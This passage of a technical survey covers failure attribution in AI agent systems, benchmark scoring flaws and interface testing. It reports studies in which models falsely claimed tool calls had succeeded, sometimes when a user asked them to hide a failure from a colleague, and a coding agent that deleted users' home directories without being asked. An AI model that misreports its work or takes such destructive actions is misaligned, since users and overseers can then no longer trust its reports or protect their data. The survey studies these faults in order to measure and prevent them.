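The last row comes from the coding-agent test in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, in which a data service refused access. Without the added guidance, Qwen3-8B still wrote a results file in two of six runs, and Qwen3-32B did so in three of six. With the guidance, neither model wrote one, and both reported the refusal in every run.

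A model can be less likely to give false reports when the tool result states the failure plainly. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that never contained a usable answer. The model gave no false reports when the result had the status "error". When the status was "ok" and the value was redacted, 45.3% of its replies were what the researchers call dishonest. Their label is broad and includes replies that pass on a corrupted string such as `#Zx!!` as the account balance, which would fool far fewer users than an invented balance of 4,182.30 dollars.

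The missing error signal is only part of the explanation. When Sethi and colleagues told the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before each answer, the share of dishonest replies across all kinds of failure fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The tool results were as bad as before, so the model could already recognise most of the failures, but it had lacked a prompt to check for them and an accepted way to report them. The researchers also examined the prompts of nine agent frameworks, and none included instructions for handling a failed tool.

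The new instruction still needs to be tested with working tools. Every tool result in this benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have scored perfectly.

The strongest evidence of dishonesty comes from cases where the model can plainly see the failure. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, showed models a request and a failed tool result, then read their replies for claims of success. These are the newest models in any of the studies here:

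| Model | No special instruction | Told not to make unsupported claims | Required to state status and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |

Four-fifths of the tasks put pressure on the model, for instance by demanding a choice between given answers or asking it to conceal the failure, so the rates in the first column don't represent ordinary use. With no special instruction, the three models falsely claimed success in 85.0% of forced-choice tasks, but almost never in neutral or merely urgent ones. They could evidently report a failure truthfully, and usually did unless the user pushed for something else.

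Even here, whether a response is deceptive depends on what the user would understand. Someone who demands a yes or no after a tool has failed may realise that the answer is a guess. If the model hides a failure from a colleague at the user's request, it deceives the colleague, not the user. Deception would be clearer if a model read an explicit error and then, under no pressure, gave a false report to the person relying on it. Such reports were rare in this study, though each model was tested on only 20 neutral tasks.

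None of these experiments covers GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, the latest generation. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes sessions from everyday internal use in which the model skipped easy checks and presented guesses as facts. This is a similar fault in a stronger model, but the sessions weren't tests with deliberately broken tools, so they don't give a comparable failure rate.

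A model's written reasoning can help show whether it knowingly misreported a tool failure. A statement such as "the tool failed, but I'll say it worked" is nearly conclusive evidence that it did. If the reasoning doesn't mention the failure, that is much weaker evidence that the model missed it, since a model can use information without mentioning it. Investigators can also show the same tool result to a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier conversation, as Anthropic did for the cybersecurity incidents. If the copy recognises the failure at once, the result was clear enough to read, and the explanation must lie in the rest of the conversation or in how the model responded to it.

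## Assigning a failure to the model, the harness or the tool

The question of which part of an agent system is to blame for a failure can mean which part first violated the contract, which fix would have prevented the failure, or who should make that fix, and these can have different answers.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said the model had deleted home directories by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). It had first tried to set up a temporary directory by changing `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their machines, with no sandbox and no automatic review.

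| Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| Which part first departed from the contract? | The model, which wrote a deletion nobody had asked for |
| Which repair would have prevented the loss? | A sandbox that protects the home directory, or a model that doesn't make this mistake |
| Who ought to make the repair? | Debatable: users can turn the sandbox on, but OpenAI trains the model and designs the settings |

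According to the press report *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, OpenAI planned to update its system instructions and give users stronger guidance on permissions. The failure in this case can be attributed both to the model's actions and to the sandbox being off.

### What a trajectory leaves out

To find the first departure, most people read the trajectory, which doesn't show what each hop received.

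In the Windows sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, 426 shell calls failed with a Bash or Python parse error. The model's text was at fault in only 84 of them. In 306, the path had changed valid text, and the agent received an error that seemed to be about its own writing. The other 36 failed in a further interpreter that the command itself had started. The researchers separated these cases in three steps:

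1. They parsed the model's text with the interpreter meant to receive it, without running anything. If the text didn't parse, the model had made the error.
2. If it did parse, they sent it along the path to a witness, which reports what arrives. A difference meant that the path was at fault.
3. If the text arrived intact and started another interpreter, they placed the failure there.

The software that serves the model can also cause errors that seem to come from the model. In October 2025, Codex users reported answers that switched language mid-sentence. Tibo traced this to a bug in constrained sampling, which had pushed the model into token sequences unlike those it normally handles. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a larger case, in which three changes to the product around the model affected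 different users at different times. The model's weights hadn't changed, but users thought it had got worse.

Fuller records make failures easier to locate. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the inputs and outputs of each component in an agent system. A language model given the full record named the right step in 30% of failures, compared with 17% when given only the outputs. The record includes tool arguments and results but not what each hop received, so it still wouldn't show where a call changed.

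### The Who&When judges

Who&When is a set of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, labelled each one with a responsible agent and a decisive step. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if run $\tau$ fails, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after someone corrects agent $i$'s action at step $t$. The action is a decisive error if

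$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several actions qualify, the earliest one counts. The researchers then asked language models to find it in three ways:

- **All at once.** The judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees.
- **Binary search.** The judge picks the half of the log that contains the mistake, then halves that again until one step is left.

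The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

This definition can't assign a failure to a hop, because it allows only agents and steps as answers. Suppose again that the payments server reads the amount as cents. Replacing the model's 1250 with 125000 would get the supplier the right amount, so going by the outcome alone, the model's correct call would look like the decisive error. The prompt in *Co-Harness* (2026) leans toward the harness instead, since five of the six causes it offers the judge are in the harness and the other is called "agent_error".

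Even among agents, which one is at fault depends on the definition. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Under the definition in Who&When, the first agent is at fault because correcting its mistake would have saved the run, while under the one in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the fault lies with the checker because the run was still recoverable until the checker missed the error. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently labeled 289 logs and disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. Some of these disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task.

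A high score can also result from where the labels fall in a run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined runs in which agents often failed by leaving something out. On three sets of these runs, always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 67% to 96% of the time, which beat every trained method in the comparison.

### The test on production failures

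Yang and colleagues compared the Who&When judges with their own hop-by-hop method on 102 failures from the Windows sessions. Two annotators had attributed 56 of these failures to the path and 46 to the model or a further interpreter.

| Method | Path failures found (of 56) | Other failures blamed on the path (of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once judge | 0 | 0 |
| Step-by-step judge | 29 | 20 |
| Binary-search judge | 25 | 20 |
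| Language model instead of the hop observations | 8 | 0 |
| Hop-by-hop, comparing texts as strings | 13 | 5 |
| Hop-by-hop, comparing parsed texts | 54 | 1 |

The all-at-once judge attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the language model. The step-by-step judge attributed 52% of the path failures to the path, but also 43% of the other failures, so its verdict is very weak evidence of the cause.

The researchers built both the winning method and the test, and several details of the test matter:

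- They drew the sample separately within each of their method's verdicts, so 56 of 102 isn't an estimate of how often the path is to blame.
- They started with 117 failures and kept those on which both annotators agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The annotators didn't know the method's verdicts.
- Evidence from running the code replaced the annotators' label in 13 items across this test and a companion test. This may have made the labels more accurate, but the method relies on similar evidence.
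- All 102 failures produced an error message, so the test doesn't cover silent ones.

The comparison also puts the judges at a disadvantage. They ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an old model, with prompts written for teams of agents. The researchers had to convert the judges' answers, counting "the assistant" as a model error and "a tool" as a path error. A current model with a better prompt might do much better, particularly if it can account for the quirks of Windows shells. But it would still have to infer what each hop received, which the hop-by-hop method observes.

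### Replaying a run with one hop repaired

Replay provides a check that doesn't depend on the annotators. Let $Y(a, \Pi) = 1$ if the recorded actions $a$ complete the task on path $\Pi$, and let $\Pi'$ be the same path with one hop repaired. That hop caused the failure if

$$Y(a, \Pi) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad Y(a, \Pi') = 1$$

The replay keeps the model's actions fixed, so a success can't be due to the model making a better second attempt. The INTACT replays described earlier used this check, and the repair recovered most of the failed tasks in which a call changed and none of the others.

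*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead keeps the path fixed, lets the model choose again at one step, and measures how the outcomes change. When Yang and colleagues ran this method with eight new attempts per step, at least one attempt succeeded in 12 of the 67 failures where a call had been changed and in 29 of the 53 where none had. A successful new attempt therefore doesn't show whether the path was at fault, because the model may have found a call that the faulty hop doesn't change.

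A replay can show that a hop caused a failure only if it repairs or bypasses that hop. QuoteBench's replay sends commands through a temporary file, which bypasses the harness's wrapper but not the later handover to the program. It found all 20 failures caused by the wrapper and none of the 48 caused by the handover. When both hops were faulty, it found only the failures that repairing the wrapper alone would fix.

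If the model does get to act again, the replay needs a control, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try for no particular reason. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, replace the action $a_t$ at step $t$ with a new action $a'$ and let the agent continue five times. They also replay the original action five times as a placebo. The score is the difference in success rates:

$$\hat{\rho}(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

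Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring of 13 models, raised the success rate on 62 failures by 51.3 points, though the differences between models weren't statistically reliable. Canale and Soulis point out that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause, so their score can show which repair would have worked without identifying the part that first went wrong.

The restored state also has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. The restored runs diverged from the live run in 9 states when the tools' failure rate was 5% and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved files were identical, but they left out the position of the random number generator. Restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies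 would have hidden the problem.

Replay is harder still for an agent that pays invoices, because a replay against the real bank would pay them again. Investigators need a simulated bank instead, and the simulation may not reproduce the fault they are looking for.

### Where users and developers disagree

In the study of 255 agent-reactive bugs, Chen and colleagues also recorded which component users and developers wanted fixed. Users proposed a code change to the harness in 114 issues and complained about the harness in another 54, five of which also included complaints about the model. Together, these account for 168 issues (66%). Users blamed only the model in 7 issues and took no position in 80.

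Developers responded quite differently depending on what the model had done:

| What the model did | Merged harness fix | Attributed to the model | Unclear | No developer reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 11 | 22 | 24 | 10 |
| Gave an unexpected argument | 22 | 5 | 28 | 7 |
| Broke the message template | 18 | 5 | 17 | 9 |
| Made an untrue claim | 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| Other behaviours | 10 | 2 | 36 | 9 |
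| Total | 62 | 39 | 116 | 38 |

Developers mostly changed the harness where a program could check a rule, for example by rejecting a file-reading call that has no path. They more often blamed the model when its output was well-formed but wrong. Only 19 issues had open conflict, with users wanting a harness fix and developers blaming the model. More often, nobody settled the matter. Of the 114 issues with a user's code change, 67 reached no clear outcome, 43 ended in a merge, and 4 ended with a developer blaming the model.

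A merged fix shows which component developers changed, but the failure may have begun in another. In LangChain issue 11408, the model was instructed to answer YES or NO but wrote "Not relevant (NO)". The developers changed the parser to accept that answer.

Developers can also fix both the model and the harness. When Codex deleted and recreated files after failed edits, Tibo announced that the team would train future models not to do this and would limit risky sequences of edits in the meantime.

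### Who should make the repair

One argument for leaving the repair to the model is that no harness will ever anticipate every fault. Companies connect agents to tools they don't control, and much of a tool's contract exists only in ordinary language, which a program can't enforce. A more capable model helps with all of these tools, while a workaround in one harness helps only that harness and may become outdated. Models already cope with many faults, and in the production sessions agents recovered from 162 of the 306 path-caused parse errors by retrying.

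The case for assigning a failure to the harness is that a model can't correct a change it can't observe. Yang and colleagues asked 13 models to make a Git commit whose message contained quotation marks, using a Windows launch that strips those marks. Every model wrote a correct command, but the intended message arrived in only 1 of 39 runs, and in 19 runs the model wrongly claimed success. Recovery also costs money, since each production call that eventually succeeded used 3.9 times the tokens of a clean request. Even if a model usually avoids a fault, there is no guarantee that it always will, which matters for payments.

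An experiment could help decide between these views by running the same tasks on the original path and on a repaired one, with models of increasing ability, and comparing each model's success rate on the two paths. The results would favour relying on the model if the gap closes as models improve, without extra cost or false reports, and repairing the harness if strong models still fail tasks on the original path that they complete on the repaired one.

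Existing results suggest that where to assign a failure depends on what the model knows. In QuoteBench, GPT-5.6-sol handled the extra parser well only after the researchers told it about the parser. A harness's developers have that information, but the model doesn't unless it is told.

When a model ignores an instruction, the cause depends partly on whether the instruction reached it intact. If a summary dropped the instruction, the harness was at fault. If the instruction arrived intact and a stronger model follows it in the same harness, the fault lies with the weaker model.

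It makes sense to hold the harness responsible for delivering calls unchanged and reporting failures accurately, and the model responsible for acting sensibly on what it receives. Neither can make a payment safe to repeat if the tool ignores idempotency keys, so the tool's developer has to fix that.

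## Why scoring the output misses these failures

Most benchmarks score an agent's output, which can be the final answer, the final state, the trajectory or a combination of these. They don't measure the hops between the model, harness and tools.

A final-answer scorer compares the agent's final message with a reference answer, or has a language model judge it. AssistantBench, a set of questions about the open web, uses reference answers. For INV-2041, such a scorer would receive the message "I've paid the invoice" but no payment record to check it against.

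A final-state scorer compares the records a run left with the records it should have left. τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, compares databases this way. The comparison can reveal a missing payment, a wrong amount or a second payment, as long as the scorer checks the system where the money moves.

A trajectory scorer checks the calls the model wrote and, in some benchmarks, the results it received. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, for example, has a track that compares calls with a function's specification. Trajectory scoring can expose a wrong argument, a needlessly repeated call or an ignored error message, but it can't show whether the tool received the call as written or whether a result was true.

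The argument that these scores miss protocol-level failures has four premises:

1. Runs with different histories at the interface can get the same score.
2. Benchmark tools seldom fail in the ways that real tools do.
3. The scorer often relies on the tool's own report of what it did.
4. The harness can hide an interface failure from the model, or cause one that then counts against the model.

If all four hold, a good score is weak evidence that an agent can handle a lost reply, and a bad score is weak evidence that the model is at fault.

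### Different histories with the same score

Let $h$ be the full history of a run, including what each hop received and every effect, and let $o(h)$ be the part that the scorer reads. The score $S$ depends only on $o(h)$, so

$$o(h) = o(h') \;\Rightarrow\; S(h) = S(h')$$

Suppose in one run the agent pays invoice INV-2041 and gets a confirmation. In another, the payment goes through but the network loses the reply, so the model tries to pay again, and the bank rejects the second transfer only because the account has reached its daily limit. Both runs end with one payment and the message "Paid", so they get the same final-answer and final-state scores. With a higher limit, the agent in the second run would have paid twice.

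How much a scorer misses depends on what it checks. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an agent tells a hotel guest it has added a quiet-room request, but the field in the booking is still empty. ThinkingBox is a simulated workplace with 507 tasks such as refunds, bookings and insurance claims, and it compares the database with the expected one after each run.

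Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used ThinkingBox to measure how many failed runs would pass weaker checks. They had 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 had failed:

| Check | Failed runs that pass it |
|---|---|
| The agent finished with a closing message and no question | 84.9% |
| It also made a call that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool result also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

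Since only 41,827 runs succeeded, failures must make up at least 56% of the runs that pass the strictest of these checks.

Li and colleagues deliberately chose weak checks, and a good trajectory scorer would also compare the arguments. The models themselves probably caused most of the failures. On average, about 80% of a model's failed runs contained a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. The comparison shows how much a state check adds to surface signs of success, but not how common protocol-level failures are.

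State checks can also pass a bad run. ThinkingBox does not score the closing message in 477 of the 507 tasks, so an agent can make the right change, misreport it to the customer and still pass. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 runs from four benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of the verdicts (18.5%). In one τ²-bench run, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred them to a human without processing either return. The run passed because the benchmark's target state was an unchanged database. The database would also have been unchanged if the agent had requested a return and the request had been lost on its way to the tool.

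### Tools that seldom fail

Many benchmarks use simplified copies of real tools. LiveClawBench, another agent benchmark, says developers commonly reduce these copies to "endpoint-level stubs" without sessions or downstream effects. If no call times out, an agent that would pay again after every timeout scores the same as one that would first check whether the payment went through.

Realistic fault rates would barely change a score. In ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 made about 3.6 record-changing calls per run over 10,140 runs. If the tools had lost 0.1% of the replies to those calls, at most about 36 runs would have been affected. If all of them had gone from pass to failure, the score would have fallen by less than 0.4 percentage points, well within its standard error of 1.9 points.

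Benchmarks that use live services encounter real failures, but may count them against the agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. Five of the 23 AssistantBench runs failed because the task was broken, for example by a dead search engine or a CAPTCHA. The study covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't show how many passes were wrong.

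This premise is becoming less true as researchers build benchmarks with deliberate faults, such as ToolMaze. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) disturbs each stage of tool calling in turn. In an audit of 140 of its records, the scorer agreed with human annotators on whether the task had succeeded in 89.5% of clear cases, but on the main error in only 81.4%. Such benchmarks test how an agent responds to faults the researchers thought of, but they don't show which faults exist in the software that connects a particular agent to its tools.

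### Scorers that rely on the tool

A final-state scorer can ignore the agent's claims, but it still depends on the tool that wrote the state. Some benchmarks don't check the state at all. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether benchmark tools behave as their interfaces describe.

They wrote a contract for each tool from the text that describes it, such as its documentation, schema and replies. Their checker then started a fresh copy of the benchmark's environment, recorded its state, called the tool and checked how the state had changed. They counted a simplification as harmless only if the agent could read about it, so a comment in the source code didn't count, because no agent sees it.

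The audit defines six classes of defect:

| Defect | What the tool does | Example with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | Reports success without making the change | Replies "Paid" and sends nothing |
| Unenforced precondition | Acts although a stated condition is false | Pays an invoice that nobody has approved |
| Ignored argument | Leaves the same state whatever the argument's value | Ignores the requested payment date |
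| Partial effect | Makes some of the promised changes | Pays but leaves the invoice marked as open |
| Invariant break | Breaks a rule of the system after permitted calls | Lets the balance and the ledger disagree |
| Reset leak | Keeps changes after a reset | Carries a payment over into the next test |

Bellibatlu and colleagues found the first four classes in published benchmarks. They tested for the other two with planted defects only. Among 34 state-changing tools in four benchmarks, they confirmed seven defects:

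- MedAgentBench, which simulates electronic health records, reports writes that it never makes.
- τ²-bench adds data to suspended phone lines, although the tool's documentation requires an active line. The code for this check is there, but commented out.
- τ²-bench also cancels flight bookings without releasing the seats.
- AgentDojo, a security benchmark, has three defective tools. One can't turn off a scheduled payment's recurring setting, another drops the end time of a car rental, and the third never sends the invitation email it promises.
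- MM-ToolSandbox, which tests agents that work with images, ignores a requested sort order.

The MedAgentBench defect has the most serious effect on scores. Its developers chose not to carry out writes and said so in their paper, but the agent receives the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully". The graders treat that message as evidence, and for the benchmark's 150 tasks that require an action, none of them reads the written record back. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0% to 71.33%, therefore measure whether the model composed the right request. An agent that read the record to check its work would find no change, so the benchmark can't reward such checks.

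The phone-line defect shows how a scorer can reward a faulty tool. Bellibatlu and colleagues changed 1,120 reference solutions that add data to a line so that they suspend the line first and reactivate it afterwards. The scorer gave full marks to all 1,120 runs with the defective tool and failed all 1,120 with the repaired one, which correctly refused to add data to a suspended line.

Comparing databases can also miss a defect in the tools. τ²-bench produces the expected database for its airline tasks by running the reference calls through the same tools the agent uses. The cancellation tool does not release the seats, so if both runs cancel a booking, the two databases contain the same error and therefore match.

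These defects may have had little effect on τ²-bench's published scores. The researchers replayed ten of its reference solutions, and none triggered either defect. They built the 1,120 runs by hand and haven't measured how often an agent would produce such a run.

The audit also had low sensitivity. The researchers planted 51 defects in real tools. The checker detected 11 and missed 33, and the other 7 tests gave no usable result. In 29 of the 33 misses, a clause covered the defect but no test call revealed it. All 25 of the checker's flags on planted defects were correct, but it also flagged two of five harmless cases that resembled defects.

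Reading the code or running a simple scan of it had already found the seven original defects, and the checker only confirmed them. When the researchers tested twelve more AgentDojo tools, the checker found one new defect: cancelled events still appeared in the calendar. At least 5 of AgentDojo's 25 state-changing tools differ from their advertised behaviour. That rate doesn't apply to the other benchmarks, two of which the researchers chose because they already knew of their defects.

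### Harnesses that hide or cause failures

Unlike most benchmarks, ComtradeBench includes faults in the service the agent uses. The agent has to collect trade records from a service that splits them across pages, duplicates some rows and sometimes fails. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues built the benchmark and audited it in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) after noticing that its scores barely differed. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, and a rule-based program with no model scored 96.8.

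They traced this to both the harness and the scorer. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the results, so the model had almost nothing to decide. The scorer checked the form of the submission and the agent's own account of its work. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones, and an empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648.

The researchers then replaced the harness, the scorer or both. Their new scorer compares the submitted records with the true ones:

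$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{N_{\text{submitted}} + N_{\text{true}}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of distinct correct records, so missing, invented and duplicate records all lower the score. The table shows four of the seven models on one task:

| Model | Old harness, old scorer | Old harness, new scorer | New harness, old scorer | New harness, new scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
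| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

All seven models submitted identical data under the old harness, so even an accurate scorer couldn't distinguish between them. When the new harness left the decisions to the model, the old scorer gave Llama more than half marks for submissions with no correct records.

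The experiment used only five runs per cell, and Llama's score of zero reflects both how well it handles faults and its trouble writing out a long list. When the harness took over the paging and wrote the final file, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a condition. If $D_{\text{claimed}}$ is the set of decisions that a benchmark is supposed to test and $D_{\text{model}}$ is the set that the harness leaves to the model, the score is evidence about the model only if

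$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

A benchmark of recovery from timeouts fails this condition if its harness retries every timed-out call itself.

A harness can also lower a score. Yang and colleagues built IEC-Bench from the kinds of altered call that they had observed in real sessions. It includes 135 chains of three to seven calls, in which later calls depend on earlier results. They ran two older open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Hermes-3, with the calls travelling by different routes:

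| Route | Qwen2.5-72B's lead, in chains | Lead after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Direct JSON arguments | 29 | – |
| PowerShell, command passed as one argument | −2 | 5 |
| PowerShell, command appended to a command line | −3 | 4 |

The launch path reversed the ranking. Repairing it restored the original order but recovered only a small part of the 29-chain lead. On a shell route that altered no calls, the three Qwen models in the study still solved 6 to 26 fewer chains than with direct JSON, while Hermes-3 lost none. Most of the lead therefore disappeared because Qwen2.5-72B was worse at writing its calls as shell commands than as direct JSON, and the altered calls accounted for the rest.

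Even the task description can reach the agent incomplete. When a launcher passed the instructions for 46 Windows tasks to the agent Qwen Code as a command-line argument, 33 of the tasks lost all instructions after the first line break. Yang and colleagues ran ten tasks this way, and every run scored zero. With the same instructions in a file, Qwen Code passed 6 of 30 runs, close to its 7 of 30 on Linux. Readers of a leaderboard that listed only the model's name would have blamed the model for those zeros.

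### What final-state checks do catch

One objection is that comparing final states already catches the most harmful of these failures, such as duplicate payments. In Li and colleagues' data, 43.3% of the failed runs had an extra, unintended effect and 25.4% lacked an expected one. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted a database write in a successful run of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the run's score fell from 1 to 0. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 recorded failures from WorkArena, which checks business records directly.

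The objection holds for effects that leave a record in the benchmark's database. Microsoft adds that final-state evaluation works only if the benchmark controls the starting state and every way the state can change. A company's live payments system doesn't meet that condition, because clerks, suppliers and other programs change it too. Other effects leave no record to compare. AgentDojo's simulated environment has no field for the invitation email that its tool fails to send, so a run that sent the email and one that didn't would end in the same state.

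### Whether the whole system is what matters

Another objection is that users don't care which part did the work. If the harness recovers from every lost reply, the clerk gets the right payment, and the combined system deserves a high score.

In their paper on disclosing the harness, Zhang and colleagues accept this for someone choosing a system to deploy, but not for a ranking of models. They tested three models of similar ability on 100 programming tasks under three harnesses, ranging from a bare loop to one with retries, self-checks and rollback. Changing the harness for a given model moved the score by 8.5 to 13.0 percentage points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by at most 5.0.

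They also counted how often two models swapped places when the harness changed, and found six swaps in nine comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because each score averages only two runs of the 100 tasks, and three of the six swaps depend on a half-point difference, which is a single result out of 200. The large effect of the harness is more convincing, though the researchers deliberately chose very different harnesses and closely matched models.

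Even someone who wants a score for the whole system needs to know which system was tested. A result from Linux containers may not hold for an agent that sends its commands through PowerShell. Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark result come with a "harness card" listing details such as the tools, their error messages, retry rules, context limits and permissions. Yang and colleagues ask benchmark developers to report how the harness launches commands and to keep it the same for every model.

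Both proposals would make comparisons fairer, and disclosure takes little effort. But a card only describes a configuration, so it could show that an agent used PowerShell 5.1 but not that a quotation mark disappeared from the 14th call in a run.

### Harmless faults

Deducting points for every interface fault would also be wrong. If a request to read an invoice times out and the agent repeats it successfully, the user loses a few seconds. Microsoft deliberately accepts any sequence of steps that produces the right records, including a repeated read after a temporary error. A scorer that required one fixed sequence would fail good solutions.

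There are still two reasons to record such faults separately from the score. First, they can use extra tokens, which the pass rate doesn't measure. In IEC-Bench, each passed task used 2.4 times as many tokens on the original paths as on the repaired ones. Second, a habit that is harmless with one tool can be harmful with another. An agent that repeats every call after a timeout can pass a benchmark whose tools only read data, then make the same payment twice when a company connects it to a payments tool.

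### What each kind of scoring still misses

| Scoring by | Failures that can still pass |
|---|---|
| Final answer | Missing, wrong or duplicate effects behind a plausible message |
| Final state | False reports to the user, effects that leave no record, tool defects built into the expected state, and duplicates that only luck prevented |
| Trajectory | Calls that a hop altered, false tool results, and effects that occurred after the last result |

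Final-answer scoring is the weakest of the three at catching these failures. On IEC-Bench's test cases with risky text, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs (70.1%) as complete.

Combining all three would catch most of the failures in the table, but some would still pass. Suppose the agent pays INV-2041 and then emails the supplier a two-paragraph notice. A hop cuts the email at its first line break, and the mail tool replies "Sent". The trajectory contains the full text, the agent's closing message is consistent with the tool replies, and the payment record is correct. If the benchmark records only that an email went out, the run passes every check. Finding the fault requires comparing the text the model wrote with the text the mail program received.

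## How to test the interfaces themselves

An interface test can find faults like the truncated email by recording what each program sends and receives, reading the outside system's own records, and checking both against rules written in advance. The payment of INV-2041 is a simple example of how to build one.

### Five rules for one payment

An invariant is a statement that should stay true whatever happens during a run. Five invariants cover most of what can go wrong with `pay_invoice`:

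| Invariant | What has to hold | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| One result | Each call identifier gets exactly one result | The messages from harness to model |
| Same meaning | The server acts on the invoice and amount that the model wrote | The model's call and the server's instruction to the bank |
| One effect | One logical payment moves money at most once | The bank's ledger |
| True success | If a result reports success, the money moved | The result and the ledger |
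| Confirmed claim | The agent says it has paid only after the server or bank has confirmed it | The agent's messages and the tool results |

The trajectory is usually enough to check the first and last of these, but the other three need records from outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol requires unique request numbers, which help a little with the first, but a harness can still give the model the same reply twice.

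An agent that never pays anyone satisfies all five invariants, so the tests also need a rule about progress, such as requiring the agent to pay each approved invoice or refer it to a clerk within a day. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) replayed recorded tool calls under five sets of restrictions while injecting faults. The strictest set cut the share of successful tasks from 35.6% to 6.7%. Without a progress rule, it could have looked like a cure for excessive retries, because the ratio of calls made to calls needed fell from 3.8 to 1.4.

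### Where the exchange can break

The next step is to combine each point of failure with each way the caller might respond. In the table below, "retry" means paying again without checking, and "query" means looking for the payment and paying only if it is missing. The server ignores idempotency keys, and the harness gives the model a "timed out" result when the time limit passes. Each cell names the invariants that break.

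| Where the exchange fails | Retry | Assume success | Stop | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before dispatch | None | True success, confirmed claim | None | None |
| After the request arrives, before the payment | None | True success, confirmed claim | None | None |
| After the payment, before the reply | One effect | Confirmed claim | None | One effect, if the bank's records lag |
| The reply comes after the time limit | One effect, one result | Confirmed claim, one result | One result | One result, and one effect if the records lag |
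| The reply comes twice | One result | One result | One result | One result |

The "one result" entries apply only if the harness passes every reply to the model. The caller's policy makes no difference in the last row because the first copy of the reply already confirms the payment. The progress rule matters because stopping, though it looks safest, can leave the supplier unpaid.

The second row assumes that the server has crashed and won't resume the payment. If the server is only slow, a retry can cause a second payment. This can happen even if the client first checks whether the payment went through, because the check may run before the payment does. A tester should therefore run this row with both a crashed server and a slow one.

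Running the same 20 cases with an idempotency key tests whether the server honours the key. If it does, "one effect" disappears from the table. "Same meaning" never appears there, because none of these failures changes the arguments.

Under MCP's July 2026 revision, a server that needs a confirmation in the middle of a call returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. A test should check that the server doesn't make the payment on the first request or discard the second as a duplicate. It should also check that the client treats results from older servers, which lack this marker, as complete, as MCP requires.

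### Conformance checks

The least demanding layer of testing checks each program against the written standard. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* describes the official test suite. The suite tests a server by connecting to it as a client, sending requests and checking the replies. It tests a client by starting a test server and recording what the client does. Developers can list the tests they expect to fail. The run then reports an error if any other test fails, or if a listed test starts to pass, so that developers know to update the list.

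The results affect how the project ranks its software development kits (SDKs). Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a pass rate of 100% for the top tier and 80% for the second, with no minimum for the third. The rate excludes pending, skipped and disputed tests, and experimental features. No tier requires extensions such as tasks, so an SDK can score 100% without supporting checks on a long job.

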